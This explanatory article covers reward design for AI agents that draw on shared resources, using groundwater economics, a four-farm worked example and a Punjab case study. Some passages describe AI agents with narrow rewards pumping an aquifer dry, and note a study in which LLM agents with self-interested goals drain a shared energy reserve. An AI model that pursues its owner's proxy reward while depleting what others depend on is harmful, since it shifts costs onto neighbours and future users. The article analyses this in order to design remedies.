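# Reward design for AI agents that use shared resources such as groundwater

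## What is a common-pool resource, and what does a reward function tell an agent that uses one?

Reward design means deciding what counts as success for an AI agent. For an agent that runs a farm's sprinklers, success might mean a heavy harvest or a good profit. Many agents use resources that their owners share with other people, such as an aquifer (a layer of rock or sediment that holds water and yields it to wells), a neighbourhood battery or a pool of processors. If the sprinkler agent's score covers only its owner's harvest, it leaves out the harm that pumping does to the neighbours, and an agent that gets better at its job may also empty the aquifer faster. Researchers have proposed several ways to restrain such agents. Judging between them takes some economics, most of it decades old, and some understanding of how an agent comes to have a goal.

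### Shared water

A common-pool resource is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes this second property as subtraction in *Reformulating the Commons*. A sack of wheat has it too, but wheat is a private good because its owner can lock it in a barn. A weather forecast is a public good because nobody can easily stop a farmer from hearing it, and hearing it uses nothing up. Groundwater is a common-pool resource because pumping leaves less for others, and restricting access would require someone to find and meter every well. Fisheries, forests and grazing land are also common-pool resources.

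An aquifer's stock is the amount of water in the ground now, and its flow is recharge, the amount that nature adds in a year. Recharge is mostly rain that seeps down past the roots, plus some leakage from streams and lakes. In *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources*, a US Geological Survey circular, Alley, Reilly and Franke (1999) estimate that anywhere from a tiny fraction to about half of annual precipitation becomes recharge. The stock can be enormous compared with recharge. Groundwater makes up about a quarter of the world's freshwater, while rivers, lakes and soil moisture together hold less than one percent. A large stock carries farms through long droughts, but it also lets them pump more than recharge for many years before they notice a problem at the pump.

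The bookkeeping is simple if one leaves aside the water that seeps out naturally into springs and rivers:

stock next year = stock this year + recharge − extraction

Overdraft is extraction in excess of recharge, and it lowers the stock. Hydrologists often use the word to imply a judgement. Alley and colleagues reserve "overdraft" for withdrawals that people consider excessive and call a long decline in storage "ground-water mining", which implies no blame. In both cases, extraction exceeds recharge. They also note that a sensible plan may draw the stock down in dry years and let it recover in wet ones, so the concern is repeated years of overdraft rather than a single one.

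Indian Wells Valley in California's Mojave Desert, where farmers grow pistachios and alfalfa, had such a run. Groundwater Exchange's *Groundwater storage declines* quotes the local water agency's estimate that between 2011 and 2015 outflow was about four times inflow, and the basin lost roughly 25,000 acre-feet of storage a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). By those estimates, inflow was only about 8,300 acre-feet a year. To stop the decline without a new source of water, users would have had to reduce pumping until total outflow fell by three quarters.

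A farmer notices the water table, the level below which water fills the ground completely. As it sinks, each litre has to be pumped further to the surface. CAST's *Aquifer Depletion* (2024), from an American association of agricultural scientists, lists the loss of a long-term supply and the rising cost of pumping as the most obvious consequences. Wells also become less productive, it adds, so owners may have to drill new ones. These consequences affect everyone over the aquifer, including people who pumped very little.

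"Common-pool" describes the resource itself, and the same aquifer can exist under quite different rules about who may take the water. Under open access, anyone may take any amount. (For groundwater, "anyone" usually means anyone who has land above it and can afford a well.) Under common property, a definite group holds the resource jointly, keeps outsiders out, and has rules about how much each member may take and when. People often call both arrangements "commons", and the confusion does harm because predictions of overuse are mostly about open access. Game theory predicts that self-interested users with no rules between them will generally overuse what they share, an outcome known as the tragedy of the commons. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) examined that prediction with groups of learning agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*,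 and their motivating cases included fresh water and irrigation systems.

### How an agent gets its goal

A reward function is a rule that scores an agent's behaviour, and the agent is trained or instructed to maximize that score. Training and instruction differ enough to need separate treatment.

Training here means reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation to collect the most reward (Sutton and Barto, 2018, *Reinforcement Learning*). *Deep reinforcement learning for irrigation scheduling using high-dimensional sensor feedback* (Saikai, Peake and Chenu, 2023) describes an agent of this kind built for a wheat field at Goondiwindi in Australia. Each day the agent receives a *state*, which consists of nine numbers giving the crop's growth stage, its leaf area, the water available in five layers of soil, and the rain and irrigation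 so far that season. It then picks an *action*, applying 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 millimetres of water. Its *policy* is the rule that turns the nine numbers into a probability for each of the five amounts. In the *reward*, every millimetre applied costs 0.60 Australian dollars per hectare, and every kilogram of grain earns 0.25 dollars at harvest.

At first the policy is close to random. The program plays through a simulated season, adds up the reward that followed each day's choice, and adjusts the policy so that choices followed by high totals become more likely. Saikai and colleagues repeated this for 20,000 seasons with weather from 1981 to 2010, tuning about 1.4 million parameters. On the weather of the next ten years, the trained policy earned more than the region's conventional watering rule every year, by up to 17 percent. In the very dry season of 2019, it applied 502 millimetres of water,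 which cost about 301 dollars a hectare, and harvested 6,743 kilograms of wheat a hectare, worth about 1,686 dollars.

A millimetre of water costs 0.60 and a kilogram of grain earns 0.25, so another millimetre is worth applying whenever it is expected to add more than 2.4 kilograms of grain. Training pushes the policy to irrigate up to that point. It does not push the policy to account for anything the reward leaves out, however many seasons the program plays through.

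An agent also needs a way to compare rewards that arrive in different years. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which it marks down future rewards. At a rate *r*, a dollar that arrives *k* years from now counts as 1/(1+*r*)^*k* dollars today. A dollar twenty years off counts as about 38 cents at 5 percent and about 15 cents at 10 percent, so a higher rate makes the agent less patient. Computer scientists usually use a discount factor instead, γ = 1/(1+*r*), and a γ near 1 means the agent is patient. Some call γ itself the "discount rate", including course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), which describe an agent with γ = 0 as "myopic", meaning that it looks only at the next reward. The wheat agent does not discount rewards within its season, but anything that happens after harvest counts for zero, which is harsher than any ordinary discount rate.

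An LLM agent is a large language model that acts repeatedly, through tools or decisions, to pursue an objective given in text. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) puts four copies of one model in charge of four electricity users who share an energy reserve. Under the prompt, each copy's goal is to maintain "your own operational continuity for as long as the run lasts", defined as keeping the night's demand served, avoiding expensive power from the grid, and holding useful charge in a private battery. The prompt also includes a warning that heavy use of the reserve lowers its future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to preserve the reserve or cooperate. The copies cannot communicate with one another. Each can request only as much energy as it still needs to meet that night's demand after using its own battery, but no rule keeps the group's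 total within what the reserve regains in a day. Apart from that cap and the fixed number of users, this is close to open access.

A goal stated in words leaves more open to interpretation than one stated in numbers. To compute benchmarks for comparison, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had to express "continuity" in numbers. They chose a penalty of one point for each kilowatt-hour bought from the grid and half a point for each kilowatt-hour of demand switched off, but someone else might have chosen other weights. The prompt also contains no discount factor, so how much weight the agent gives the future depends on how the model interprets a phrase like "as long as the run lasts". Training an agent fixes that weight, whether or not the designer chooses it deliberately, but a designer who prompts an agent may not know the weight until the agent has run for a while.

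### What the private reward leaves out

Put in general form, the farm agent's reward is

reward = crop price × yield − pumping cost per unit × water pumped

Each term here is a private proxy or part of one. A private proxy is a measurable goal of one user, such as crop yield, that stands in for everything people care about. Designers use proxies because they can measure a harvest directly but not a valley's prospects. *NDRL* (2025), a design for cotton irrigation and fertilizer, uses yield as the baseline reward and main target and adjusts it for water and nitrogen stress. The profit version is the better of the two for the aquifer because it charges for water, but the charge reflects the cost of moving the water, not its scarcity. In the wheat study, the water came from a river, and the 0.60 dollars stood for the energy needed to capture and pump it. One of the five reward functions in *Optimizing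 Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2022) has no water charge, because it represents a farm whose irrigation water is free. An agent trained on that reward has no reason to stop irrigating before the crop stops responding to more water.

When applied to a farm over an aquifer, the formula omits the agent's effects on other users and on later years. The agent's pumping lowers the water table slightly, which raises the pumping cost per unit at every well nearby, but the agent's reward includes only its own bill. Water left in the ground this year also keeps next year's pumping cheaper, but an agent whose reward covers only the period up to harvest gets no credit for leaving it there.

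Giving the agent a sensor in a monitoring well would add the water level to its state but leave its reward unchanged. An agent that knows the water level but is rewarded only for its owner's profit will use the reading to serve that profit, perhaps by pumping harder while the water is shallow and pumping costs less. The agents in the energy experiment were in roughly this position, since each saw the level of the reserve every round but had a goal that concerned only itself. Conversely, a reward that depends on the aquifer's condition does little good if nothing the agent observes reveals that condition. To look after a shared stock, an agent needs information about the stock, a reward that depends on it, and a horizon long enough for the stock to matter.

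Several kinds of agents use shared resources. Irrigation controllers decide, often once a day, how much water a field receives. *Mímir* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes the amount and a physical simulator checks it before any valve opens. Agents that share energy storage decide how much power a household puts into a common reserve and how much it draws out. Agents that share computing capacity claim processor time, or a share of some rate-limited service, from a pool that other agents also need. Computing capacity is a little less like groundwater because unused processor time can't be saved for later, so the usual problem is crowding. Depletion is a problem only where use today reduces what is available later, as with a budget that carries over.

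### Three remedies and how to judge them

An impact penalty reduces the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world, or what others can still do in it, compared with a baseline such as the agent doing nothing. An outside rule is a limit, charge or sanction that someone other than the agent sets and enforces, regardless of the agent's own reward. A multi-stakeholder reward combines the interests of several affected parties rather than reflecting only one user's.

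The first test of whether one of these restrains agents better than another is whether the stock survives under it, though "survives" needs careful definition. Alley and colleagues define sustainable use as use that people can maintain indefinitely without unacceptable consequences, and they concede that "unacceptable" is largely subjective. Where recharge is close to zero, almost any useful amount of pumping lowers the stock, so the realistic aim is to make the water last longer.

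A remedy should do more than keep the aquifer from running out, since an agent that never pumps would also achieve that. The users' combined earnings over the years should also be higher than they would have been without the remedy. This comparison depends on the discount rate. At a high enough rate, quickly pumping and selling the water can have a higher present value than conserving it, which is a reason to check both the earnings and the amount of water left.

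The last test of a remedy is whether it still works when information is poor and compliance is patchy. Information about aquifers is almost inevitably poor because groundwater moves slowly. A foot a day is fast, and the full effect of a well on nearby streams may take many years to show. Compliance is patchy because a remedy built into the agent's software restrains only the pumps that run that software, and a farmer who finds that the new controller reduces his yield can switch back to the old one.

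## Why does maximizing yield empty a shared aquifer?

The economic theory of overuse began with fisheries. In the summer of 1951, the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island for a government board. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset et al., 2024) reconstructs his work from his articles and archives. Gordon found more lobster traps than before, too many fishermen on low wages, and landings that had not risen for years. He wanted to know why fishermen earned so little from a valuable resource, and his explanation also applies to groundwater.

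### Costs that fall on other users

A fisherman deciding whether to join a fishing ground considers the average catch per boat there, because that is roughly what he will catch. He has no reason to subtract the fish that the other boats will lose to him. Boats therefore keep arriving until the average catch barely covers the cost of running a boat.

Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, turned this into a model small enough to solve by hand. The fish population is P = a − bL, so it shrinks as the total catch L grows. The catch is L = cEP, where E is the amount of fishing effort. Each unit of effort costs q, and with the price of fish set at 1 the fleet's profit is L − qE. Putting the first equation into the second gives

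L = acE / (1 + bcE)

so each boat adds less to the catch than the one before it. Suppose that on an untouched ground a unit of effort brings in four times its cost (ac = 4q). The fleet's profit is then highest at E = 1/(bc), but boats go on arriving until E = 3/(bc). Three times the effort lands one and a half times the fish, and the fleet spends its entire income on running the boats. Economists call earnings above cost "rent", and Gordon argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation was really a sign that the sea yielded none.

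*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) later gave the best-known version, which imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, but shares the damage from overgrazing with all the other herdsmen, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. He adds the animal, everyone else does the same, and the pasture fails. Taken literally, these numbers don't show a net loss, since a gain of +1 and a total loss of −1 cancel out. The argument needs the total damage to be larger than the gain, as it will be on a crowded pasture, while each herdsman's share of the damage stays smaller than the gain.

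Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that economists usually credit the theory to Gordon and to Anthony Scott, neither of whom Hardin mentions. Karpoff (2021) makes the more serious criticism that Hardin blames free choice in a world of limited capacity, whereas the older economists had traced the problem to the lack of exclusive rights to use the resource. Scott had already shown that fencing the pasture and giving it an owner might not be enough to save it, although that view implies it should be.

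### Costs that fall in later years

Gordon had contrasted the crowded fishery with one run well by a single owner. Scott replied in 1955 with *The Fishery: The Objectives of Sole Ownership*. *Tribute to Anthony Scott* (2005), by one of his former students and co-authors, explains the argument. On Gordon's assumptions, an owner who cares only about the current season will do exactly what the crowd does. Ownership changes the outcome only if the owner looks far enough ahead to care how this season's harvest affects later ones. Scott's broader point was that a fish stock is a capital asset, so running it down is an investment decision.

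A user can take too much because it ignores costs that fall on others or because it ignores the future. These two causes are hard to separate in groundwater use because most of the harm from pumping comes later. A farm that shares an aquifer equally with three others will eventually pay about a quarter of the extra pumping costs it causes. If its reward stops at harvest, it doesn't count even that quarter, and it would pump just as hard even if it owned the whole aquifer.

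Sharing an aquifer can also make pumpers short-sighted. Edwards and Guilfoos (2020), in *The Economics of Groundwater Governance Institutions Across the Globe*, assume that open access leads pumpers to ignore the future, because much of the water a farmer leaves in the ground will benefit someone else. They add that farmers usually can't tell how much their pumping costs their neighbours, and that most of the benefit of conserving water comes years later.

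In the model in *Are We Consuming Too Much Groundwater?* (Greaney, Shapiro and Wagner, 2026), users who are each too small to affect the water level pump exactly as a single owner would who gave next year zero weight. Real users fall between this extreme and a well-managed aquifer. Farmers in California's Central Valley pump as much as a single owner with a discount factor of 0.89 would, compared with a benchmark of 0.96 for a well-managed aquifer. They would also pump that much if they used the benchmark factor but acted as though 41 percent of future pumping costs depended on other people's pumping.

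Pumping data alone can't show which description is right. The difference matters when designing an agent because lengthening its horizon corrects the second cause but not the first.

### Four farms over one aquifer

A small example puts numbers on both causes. Four identical farms share an aquifer. Each pumps *w* units of water a year and earns

yearly profit = 10w − w²/2 − 0.05·D·w

where *D* is the depth to water in metres. The first two terms are the value of the crop. The first drop of water is worth 10 per unit, and each further unit is worth one less than the last, so that beyond 10 units more water adds nothing. The third term is the pumping bill, 0.05 for every unit lifted one metre. The water starts 20 metres down. Recharge is 20 units a year in total, or 5 per farm, and each unit of overdraft lowers the water by an eighth of a metre. The aquifer has a floor at 80 metres, and once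 the water sinks that far the farms can pump only what recharge brings.

An agent rewarded for yield alone ignores the pumping bill and pumps 10 units, the point at which more water stops increasing the yield. The four farms pump 40 units, the overdraft is 20, and the water level falls 2.5 metres a year, reaching the floor in 24 years. Free electricity, which farmers in Punjab receive, has the same effect on an agent rewarded for profit because it removes the pumping bill from the formula.

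If the farms do pay for electricity and look only at this year's profit, each one pumps until the last unit is worth what it costs to lift. That happens when 10 − w = 0.05·D, so at 20 metres each farm pumps 9. Overdraft is 16 units and the water drops 2 metres in the first year. At 22 metres each farm pumps slightly less, 8.9, and the decline slows a little every year:

depth after t years = 100 − 80 × 0.975^t

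The water level falls to the aquifer's floor, at a depth of 80 metres, in about 55 years. Without that floor, it would stop falling at 100 metres, where lifting water costs so much that each farm would choose to pump exactly its 5 units of recharge.

Each farm earns 40.5 in the first year, compared with 32.5 if all four had held their pumping to recharge. As the water gets deeper, each farm's profit falls. It is below 32.5 after eleven years and is 17.5 at the floor. A company that owned all four farms and judged its manager by annual profit would earn the same profits year by year, which is Scott's point.

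### The shadow price of water

For each unit it pumps, a farm should pay the shadow price, which is the total future cost to all users of taking one more unit today. Calculating this price for the four-farm aquifer takes three steps, starting from the long run, when total pumping has fallen to the 20 units of recharge.

1. One more unit pumped today leaves the water an eighth of a metre lower in every later year, if nobody pumps less to make up for it.
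2. Each extra metre adds 0.05 to the cost of every unit. With 20 units pumped a year, a metre costs the four farms 1 a year between them, and an eighth of a metre costs 0.125.
3. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a cost of 0.125 every year forever has a present value of 0.125 / 0.05 = 2.5.

A social planner, the imagined decision maker who maximizes the total benefit of all users over time, makes each farm pump until the last unit is worth its lifting cost plus the shadow price. In the long run each farm pumps 5, so

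10 − 5 − 0.05·D = 2.5

and the water settles at 50 metres. On the way there the shadow price is a little higher, about 2.9 in the first year, because the farms are still pumping more than recharge and deeper water costs them more. Each farm pumps about 6.1 units that year and the water falls by about 0.55 metres.

So the planner also deliberately overdraws the aquifer, eventually using half of the 60 metres of water above the floor. The planner considers it wasteful to leave all of that water in place, because the water near the top is cheap to lift and a good crop now is worth more than somewhat lower bills decades later. For about twenty years, the planner's farms earn more than the 32.5 they would get by pumping only recharge. After that they earn less, falling to 25 in the long run, so later farmers might reasonably object to the plan.

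How much they lose depends almost entirely on the discount rate. At 3.125 percent the shadow price is 4, and from the start the planner holds the water at 20 metres. At lower rates the planner would let the aquifer refill. At 12.5 percent the shadow price is 1, and the planner runs the water down to the floor. This may partly explain why Greaney and colleagues, who use rates of roughly 2 to 7 percent, find that the best plan for most real aquifers is to refill them. In the Central Valley that would mean cutting extraction nearly in half at first.

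Suppose that the farms are patient but selfish. Each plans over an infinite horizon with a 5 percent discount rate and counts only its own future bills, which come to a quarter of the shadow price, or 0.625. Each also takes the others' pumping as given, and none plans for the floor. They aim for the depth at which 10 − 5 − 0.05·D = 0.625. That depth is 87.5 metres, which is below the floor. They start by pumping about 8.1 units each and reach the floor at 80 metres after about 94 years, roughly four decades later than they would without foresight.

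A single owner with a discount rate of 20 percent would aim for the same 87.5 metres, so splitting the aquifer among four owners has the same long-run effect as making one owner four times as impatient. With forty farms over an aquifer ten times the size, the figure would be 98.75 metres, hardly better than if the farms didn't look ahead at all. A farm that expects its neighbours to pump part of whatever it saves has even less reason to save. Edwards and Guilfoos think real farmers may reason this way, but consider the evidence thin.

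Some field evidence suggests that a farmer's share of the effect of his own pumping matters. Basavappa and Pommer Muñoz (2025), in *Climate Maladaptation and the Commons*, studied a $1.35 billion Indian programme that mainly subsidized micro-irrigation, which delivers water precisely to the roots. They scored each subdistrict by how easily water moves sideways underground and how densely farms sit above it. Where both are high, each farmer bears only a small part of the effect of his pumping. The programme cut extraction by 9.2 percent in the lower-scoring half of subdistricts, though that estimate is statistically weak. In the higher-scoring half, extraction rose by 11.0 percent, and farmers began growing more than one crop a year on more of their land.

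Efficient irrigation makes each unit of water worth more, both now and later. A farmer who shares an aquifer with many others responds mostly to the present value and so pumps more. Software that gets more grain from each unit of water could have the same effect, and pumping would rise most where the most farms share an aquifer.

### Is managing an aquifer worth the trouble?

In 1980 the economist Micha Gisser and the mathematician David Sánchez compared unregulated pumping with the best possible plan and found that planning gained almost nothing. The result has held up fairly well and is now called the Gisser–Sánchez effect. Utrecht University's *Optimal groundwater pumping strategies that include surface water* describes it as the finding that, in many large aquifers, farmers who compete selfishly for the same water earn profits not much below those of farmers who cooperate fully. If this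 is generally true, there is little point in restraining irrigation agents.

The results for the four farms partly support this. The table shows the present value of each farm's profits, discounted at 5 percent a year, with each year's profit counted at the end of the year. The first row deducts the full cost of electricity, regardless of who pays it.

| What guides the pumping | Units per farm, first year | What happens to the water | Yearly profit per farm, long run | Present value per farm |
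|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield alone, or profit with free electricity | 10 | Floor in 24 years | 17.5 | about 502 |
| This year's profit | 9 | Floor in about 55 years | 17.5 | about 599 |
| Own profit over all years | 8.1 | Floor in about 94 years | 17.5 | about 629 |
| A cap at recharge | 5 | Stays at 20 m | 32.5 | 650 |
| Everyone's profit over all years | 6.1 | Settles at 50 m | 25 | about 662 |

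A perfect planner raises the present value by about 11 percent compared with farms that consider only the current year. That gain is worthwhile but modest, given that the planner leaves half the accessible water in the aquifer and the farms leave none. Capping pumping at the recharge rate achieves most of the gain without requiring a shadow price calculation.

The gain is small for two reasons. First, pumping costs more as the water level falls and the lift grows, so the farms cut back even without a planner. Second, future earnings are discounted. In the year when the unmanaged farms hit the floor, they earn 17.5 each and the planner's farms earn about 29, but at a 5 percent discount rate, a dollar earned 55 years from now is worth only about 7 cents today.

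In a very large aquifer, the gain from planning nearly vanishes. If a unit of overdraft lowered the water by an eightieth of a metre instead of an eighth, the shadow price would be 0.25 and the planner would aim for 95 metres, compared with 100 without a plan. Koundouri (2003), in *Potential for groundwater management*, adds that farmers' use of water responds little to its price, which she considers the most important cause of the small gain in the theoretical literature. When demand is this unresponsive, even a perfect charge changes little.

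Using satellite measurements of changes in groundwater around the world, Greaney and colleagues find that users pump 61 percent of aquifers faster than is optimal by one benchmark, and 79 percent by another. The loss comes to between $2.6 trillion and $8.4 trillion, only about 3 percent of the aquifers' value. One reason the loss is this small is that most users are not entirely short-sighted, and the median aquifer's discount factor is 0.92. Greaney and colleagues estimate that if users were entirely short-sighted, the loss would be 9.2 to 12.9 percent. The four farms that look only at this year lose just under 10 percent by the same measure, so the example represents fully short-sighted agents fairly but overstates the average farmer's loss.

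*Multi-Agent System for Groundwater Depletion Using Game Theory* (Huang, Janovsky and colleagues, 2016) simulated five Kansas irrigators as selfish agents and found that limits on pumping raised their combined earnings only slightly.

Still, many economists have found the Gisser–Sánchez effect hard to believe. Brill and Burness observed in *Planning versus competitive rates of groundwater pumping* (1994) that it seems to conflict with the common view that many aquifers will run out too soon. Most later criticism concerns what the original model left out.

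One of its assumptions was that rising pumping costs would slow the farmers down. Cheap or free power removes that restraint. If the four farms pump 10 units each and we count the cost of the electricity, no matter who pays it, the planner's advantage grows from 11 percent to about 32 percent. Pumping costs also don't restrain an agent rewarded for yield alone, because its reward doesn't include them.

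The number of farmers was also fixed. Martin (2011) lets newcomers drill wells as long as doing so is profitable, as Gordon did with boats. Competition then drives the rent to zero in the long run, while a water agency could have kept it positive, so the results no longer show a small gap between the two.

Pumping from one well lowers the water in a real aquifer unevenly. Edwards and Guilfoos explain that each well pulls down a cone of water around itself, and where cones overlap, the nearest wells can go dry while the rest of the aquifer is still full. Where water moves slowly underground, a farmer bears more of the harm from his own pumping, which weakens the case for managing the whole aquifer but strengthens the case for managing small clusters of wells.

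Heavy pumping can do permanent damage. It can make the ground sink and compress the aquifer so that it never holds as much water again, and near a coast it can draw in seawater. The four-farm example leaves out both effects. Reaching the floor there does less harm, since recharge keeps arriving and the farms keep earning, but the farms lose their reserve against drought. In a year with half the usual recharge, farms at the floor could pump only 2.5 units each, while farms with stored water could pump as much as they liked.

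The choice of discount rate matters as much as any of these. For the same aquifer and farms, the gain from the best plan is about 20 percent at a rate of 3.125 percent, nearly twice the gain at 5 percent. At 5 percent, a dollar of benefit to people fifty years from now counts for about 9 cents today. Anyone who thinks it should count for more will find the Gisser–Sánchez effect much less reassuring.

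Pumping can also cause harm beyond the farms by drying up streams that groundwater feeds and killing what lives in them. *Gisser-Sánchez revisited* (Bierkens, van Beek and Wanders, 2024) mapped the Gisser-Sánchez effect across the world and found it almost everywhere that pumping depletes the stock, but only when environmental damage was left out. When the damage was included, the best plan lowered the water noticeably less in many of the major depletion areas, and the benefit to society was larger. The planner in the four-farm example would also miss this damage because it counts only the four farms' profits.

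## What happened to the groundwater of Punjab?

The Indian state of Punjab lies on a flat plain of river sediment above a deep aquifer. From the 1960s, during the Green Revolution, governments tried to maximize wheat and rice production there, and by that measure they did very well. They did it by changing both prices in the farm reward described earlier, the price of the crop and the cost of pumping, but neither reflected the state of the aquifer.

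### How grain output came to drive the pumping

*From grain to groundwater*, by Kelkar Khambete, summarizes a study by Anandita Sarkar that traces what happened after farmers adopted high-yield seeds. The new varieties needed more irrigation than the old ones, so a farmer who planted them gained more from each extra watering.

The government's guarantee to buy wheat and rice at a price announced in advance then determined which crops farmers planted. A farmer who grows maize has to find a buyer and accept the market price. The guarantee removed most of the risk from growing rice, which farmers plant in summer and grow in flooded fields. Sunil Mittal of the Central University of Punjab estimates that rice and wheat grown in rotation use more than 80 percent of the state's groundwater, according to NDTV's *Punjab's Farmers Dig Deeper As Groundwater Levels Keep Falling*.

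The water came increasingly from tube wells, which are pipes drilled into the aquifer and fitted with a pump. Public tube wells were badly maintained and couldn't meet demand, so from the 1970s farmers drilled their own. Private wells let farmers water their crops on the day they needed it, but also brought Punjab close to open access.

Free electricity removed farmers' last reason to limit pumping. In the four-farm example, free power made little difference at first, but at a depth of 60 metres a farm with free power would still pump 10 units, while a farm that paid for its power would pump 7. In Punjab, the state's budget covers most of the rising cost of lifting water.

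These incentives reinforce each other. A farmer who switches from rice to maize gives up a guaranteed buyer and saves nothing on electricity. No single government controls all the incentives, because the central government pays for most of the grain while the state pays for the power and regulates the water.

### What the official figures show

*Dynamic Ground Water Resources & Ground Water Quality of Punjab, 2024* (2024), by India's Central Ground Water Board, explains how officials measure how heavily groundwater is used. For each block, an area averaging about 330 square kilometres, they divide the year's estimated extraction by the "extractable resource", which is recharge minus an allowance for water that leaves the aquifer naturally. A block is "safe" if extraction is up to 70 percent of that resource, "semi-critical" up to 90 percent, "critical" up to 100 percent and "over-exploited"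 above that.

The table gives the statewide figures in billions of cubic metres. The figures up to 2024 come directly from the board. The 2025 figures come from the Tribune's *Punjab tops list of India's most groundwater stressed states* and from NDTV, and the 2026 figures come from Bajwa (2026), *Punjab groundwater crisis eases as over-exploited blocks fall from 115 to 110*.

| Assessment | Recharge | Extractable | Extraction | Extraction as a share of extractable | Over-exploited blocks |
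|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 23.93 | 21.58 | 35.78 | 166% | 109 of 138 |
| 2020 | 22.80 | 20.59 | 33.85 | 164% | 117 of 150 |
| 2022 | 18.94 | 17.07 | 28.02 | 164% | 117 of 153 |
| 2023 | 18.84 | 16.98 | 27.80 | 164% | 117 of 153 |
| 2024 | 19.19 | 17.63 | 27.66 | 157% | 115 of 153 |
| 2025 | 18.60 | 16.80 | 26.27 | 156% | 111 of 153 |
| 2026 | 19.14 | 17.29 | 26.32 | 152% | 110 of 153 |

Estimated extraction fell by about a quarter between 2017 and 2026. Extraction as a percentage of the extractable resource changed much less because that resource also shrank, by a fifth. Most of both declines came before 2022. The number of blocks also changed in those years, so some of the early declines may come from how officials made the estimates.

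Extraction fell by 1.34 billion cubic metres between 2024 and 2026, all in the first year. In the second year extraction rose very slightly, and the percentage fell from 156 to 152 only because estimated recharge went up.

Punjab's aquifer is still losing water, though more slowly than it was. On the 2026 assessment's figures, users took about 9 billion cubic metres more than the extractable resource. The state water minister claimed that this assessment shows the first improvement in groundwater levels in decades, according to a Punjabi-language news report by Global Punjab TV (2026). The assessment doesn't support that, because extraction as a percentage of the extractable resource had already fallen in every assessment since 2017, and the stock keeps shrinking while that percentage is above 100.

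The count of over-exploited blocks is also a rough guide. A block that goes from 101 to 99 percent leaves the worst category, although almost nothing has changed underground. Five blocks left that category between 2024 and 2026, but the number of safe blocks fell from 22 to 20 over the same period.

### Canal water and a dry summer

The 2026 assessment links the improvement to farmers' greater use of canal water. Canal water improves the percentage because farmers who receive it need to pump less, and because some of it seeps into the ground from canals and fields and adds to recharge.

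The state's ruling party takes credit for the fall in groundwater extraction. Its spokesman Baltej Pannu told Bajwa that farmers now use 80 to 82 percent of the state's canal water, up from about 21 percent in 2022, and that the government has restored more than 400 kilometres of canals and lined over 1,000 kilometres with concrete. But if canal use has nearly quadrupled, a 6 percent fall in extraction since 2022 is surprisingly small. Farmers may have used much of the new canal water in addition to the groundwater they pumped, or the 21 percent figure for 2022 may have been too low.

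Lining canals with concrete may also reduce groundwater recharge. Less water leaks from a lined canal, so more reaches the fields at its far end, but the leaks had been feeding the aquifer. In *Decrease in Ground Water Level* (2024), a reply to a member of parliament, India's water ministry, the Ministry of Jal Shakti, named canal lining, lower rainfall and less seepage from ponds as possible reasons for the decline in extractable groundwater. Punjab has since built recharge points beside the repaired canals, which might make up for some of the loss.

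The 2026 assessment covers 2025–26, so it does not reflect the following summer. From June to September 2026 Punjab received 258.7 millimetres of rain, 41 percent below normal, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Farmers nonetheless planted a record 3.276 million hectares of rice. Canals were also less dependable than usual, because by late August the Bhakra, Pong and Ranjit Sagar reservoirs were all lower than a year earlier (Bajwa, 2026, *Punjab faces 34% monsoon deficit as key reservoirs record sharp drop*).

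A bad year could easily undo the recent gain. If the extractable resource fell back to its 2025 level and farmers pumped one billion cubic metres more, the percentage would be about 163, close to its 2023 level.

### What wells and satellites show

The extraction figure is an estimate, because most farm pumps in Punjab have no meter. Academic studies aren't always an independent check on the official figures. *A Study of Availability and Utilization of Water Resources in Punjab* (Sidhu, Sharda and Singh, 2020) also reports 166 percent, but it uses the official estimation method and the same extraction and availability figures.

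Water levels in wells are a more direct measurement. Samanpreet Kaur Baweja, a soil and water engineer at Punjab Agricultural University, told NDTV that the average water table has fallen from less than 8 metres below ground in 1998 to more than 21 metres, or about half a metre a year. In the worst-hit districts, Sangrur and Barnala, it falls by more than a metre a year.

Well measurements and official estimates both show that the aquifer is shrinking, but the official estimates imply a faster decline. An annual deficit of 9 billion cubic metres, spread over the roughly 50,000 square kilometres where the board counts recharge, equals a layer of water 18 centimetres deep. If drainable space makes up about 15 percent of the ground, a plausible figure for sandy sediment, the water table should fall by about 1.2 metres a year. The long-run average decline measured in the wells is less than half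 that. The official method may overstate extraction or miss some of the water reaching the aquifer.

Satellites provide a third source of evidence. NASA's GRACE mission flew two satellites, one behind the other, and tracked the distance between them, which changes slightly as they pass over heavier or lighter ground. Scientists can use those changes to estimate gains and losses of water. Rodell, Velicogna and Famiglietti (2009), in *Satellite-based estimates of groundwater depletion in India*, estimated that Punjab, Haryana and Rajasthan together lost 17.7 billion cubic metres of groundwater a year between 2002 and 2008. This is good evidence that the depletion is real, since it depends on neither pump counts nor well records. But the measurements cover areas too large to separate Punjab cleanly from its neighbours, and they are too old to show whether canal water has helped since 2022.

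### Has the aquifer collapsed?

Baweja also cited a warning, attributed to the Central Ground Water Board, that Punjab will exhaust its aquifer down to 300 metres by 2039. To reach 300 metres by then, the water table would have to fall from 21 metres at more than 20 metres a year, about forty times the measured long-run average. At the average rate, it would be less than 30 metres down in 2039. Amar Ujala reports that water is already at 300 feet (about 90 metres) in parts of the state.

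Punjab has largely lost the groundwater that is cheap to reach. A pump at ground level works by suction and can't raise water from much more than 8 metres down, so the shallow wells that worked in 1998 are useless where the water table is now 21 metres down. Their owners had to drill deeper and lower a more powerful pump into the well. The supply as a whole hasn't collapsed. Users extracted 26.32 billion cubic metres in 2025–26, and Mishra, in *Punjab’s groundwater crisis*, puts agriculture's share at 95 percent.

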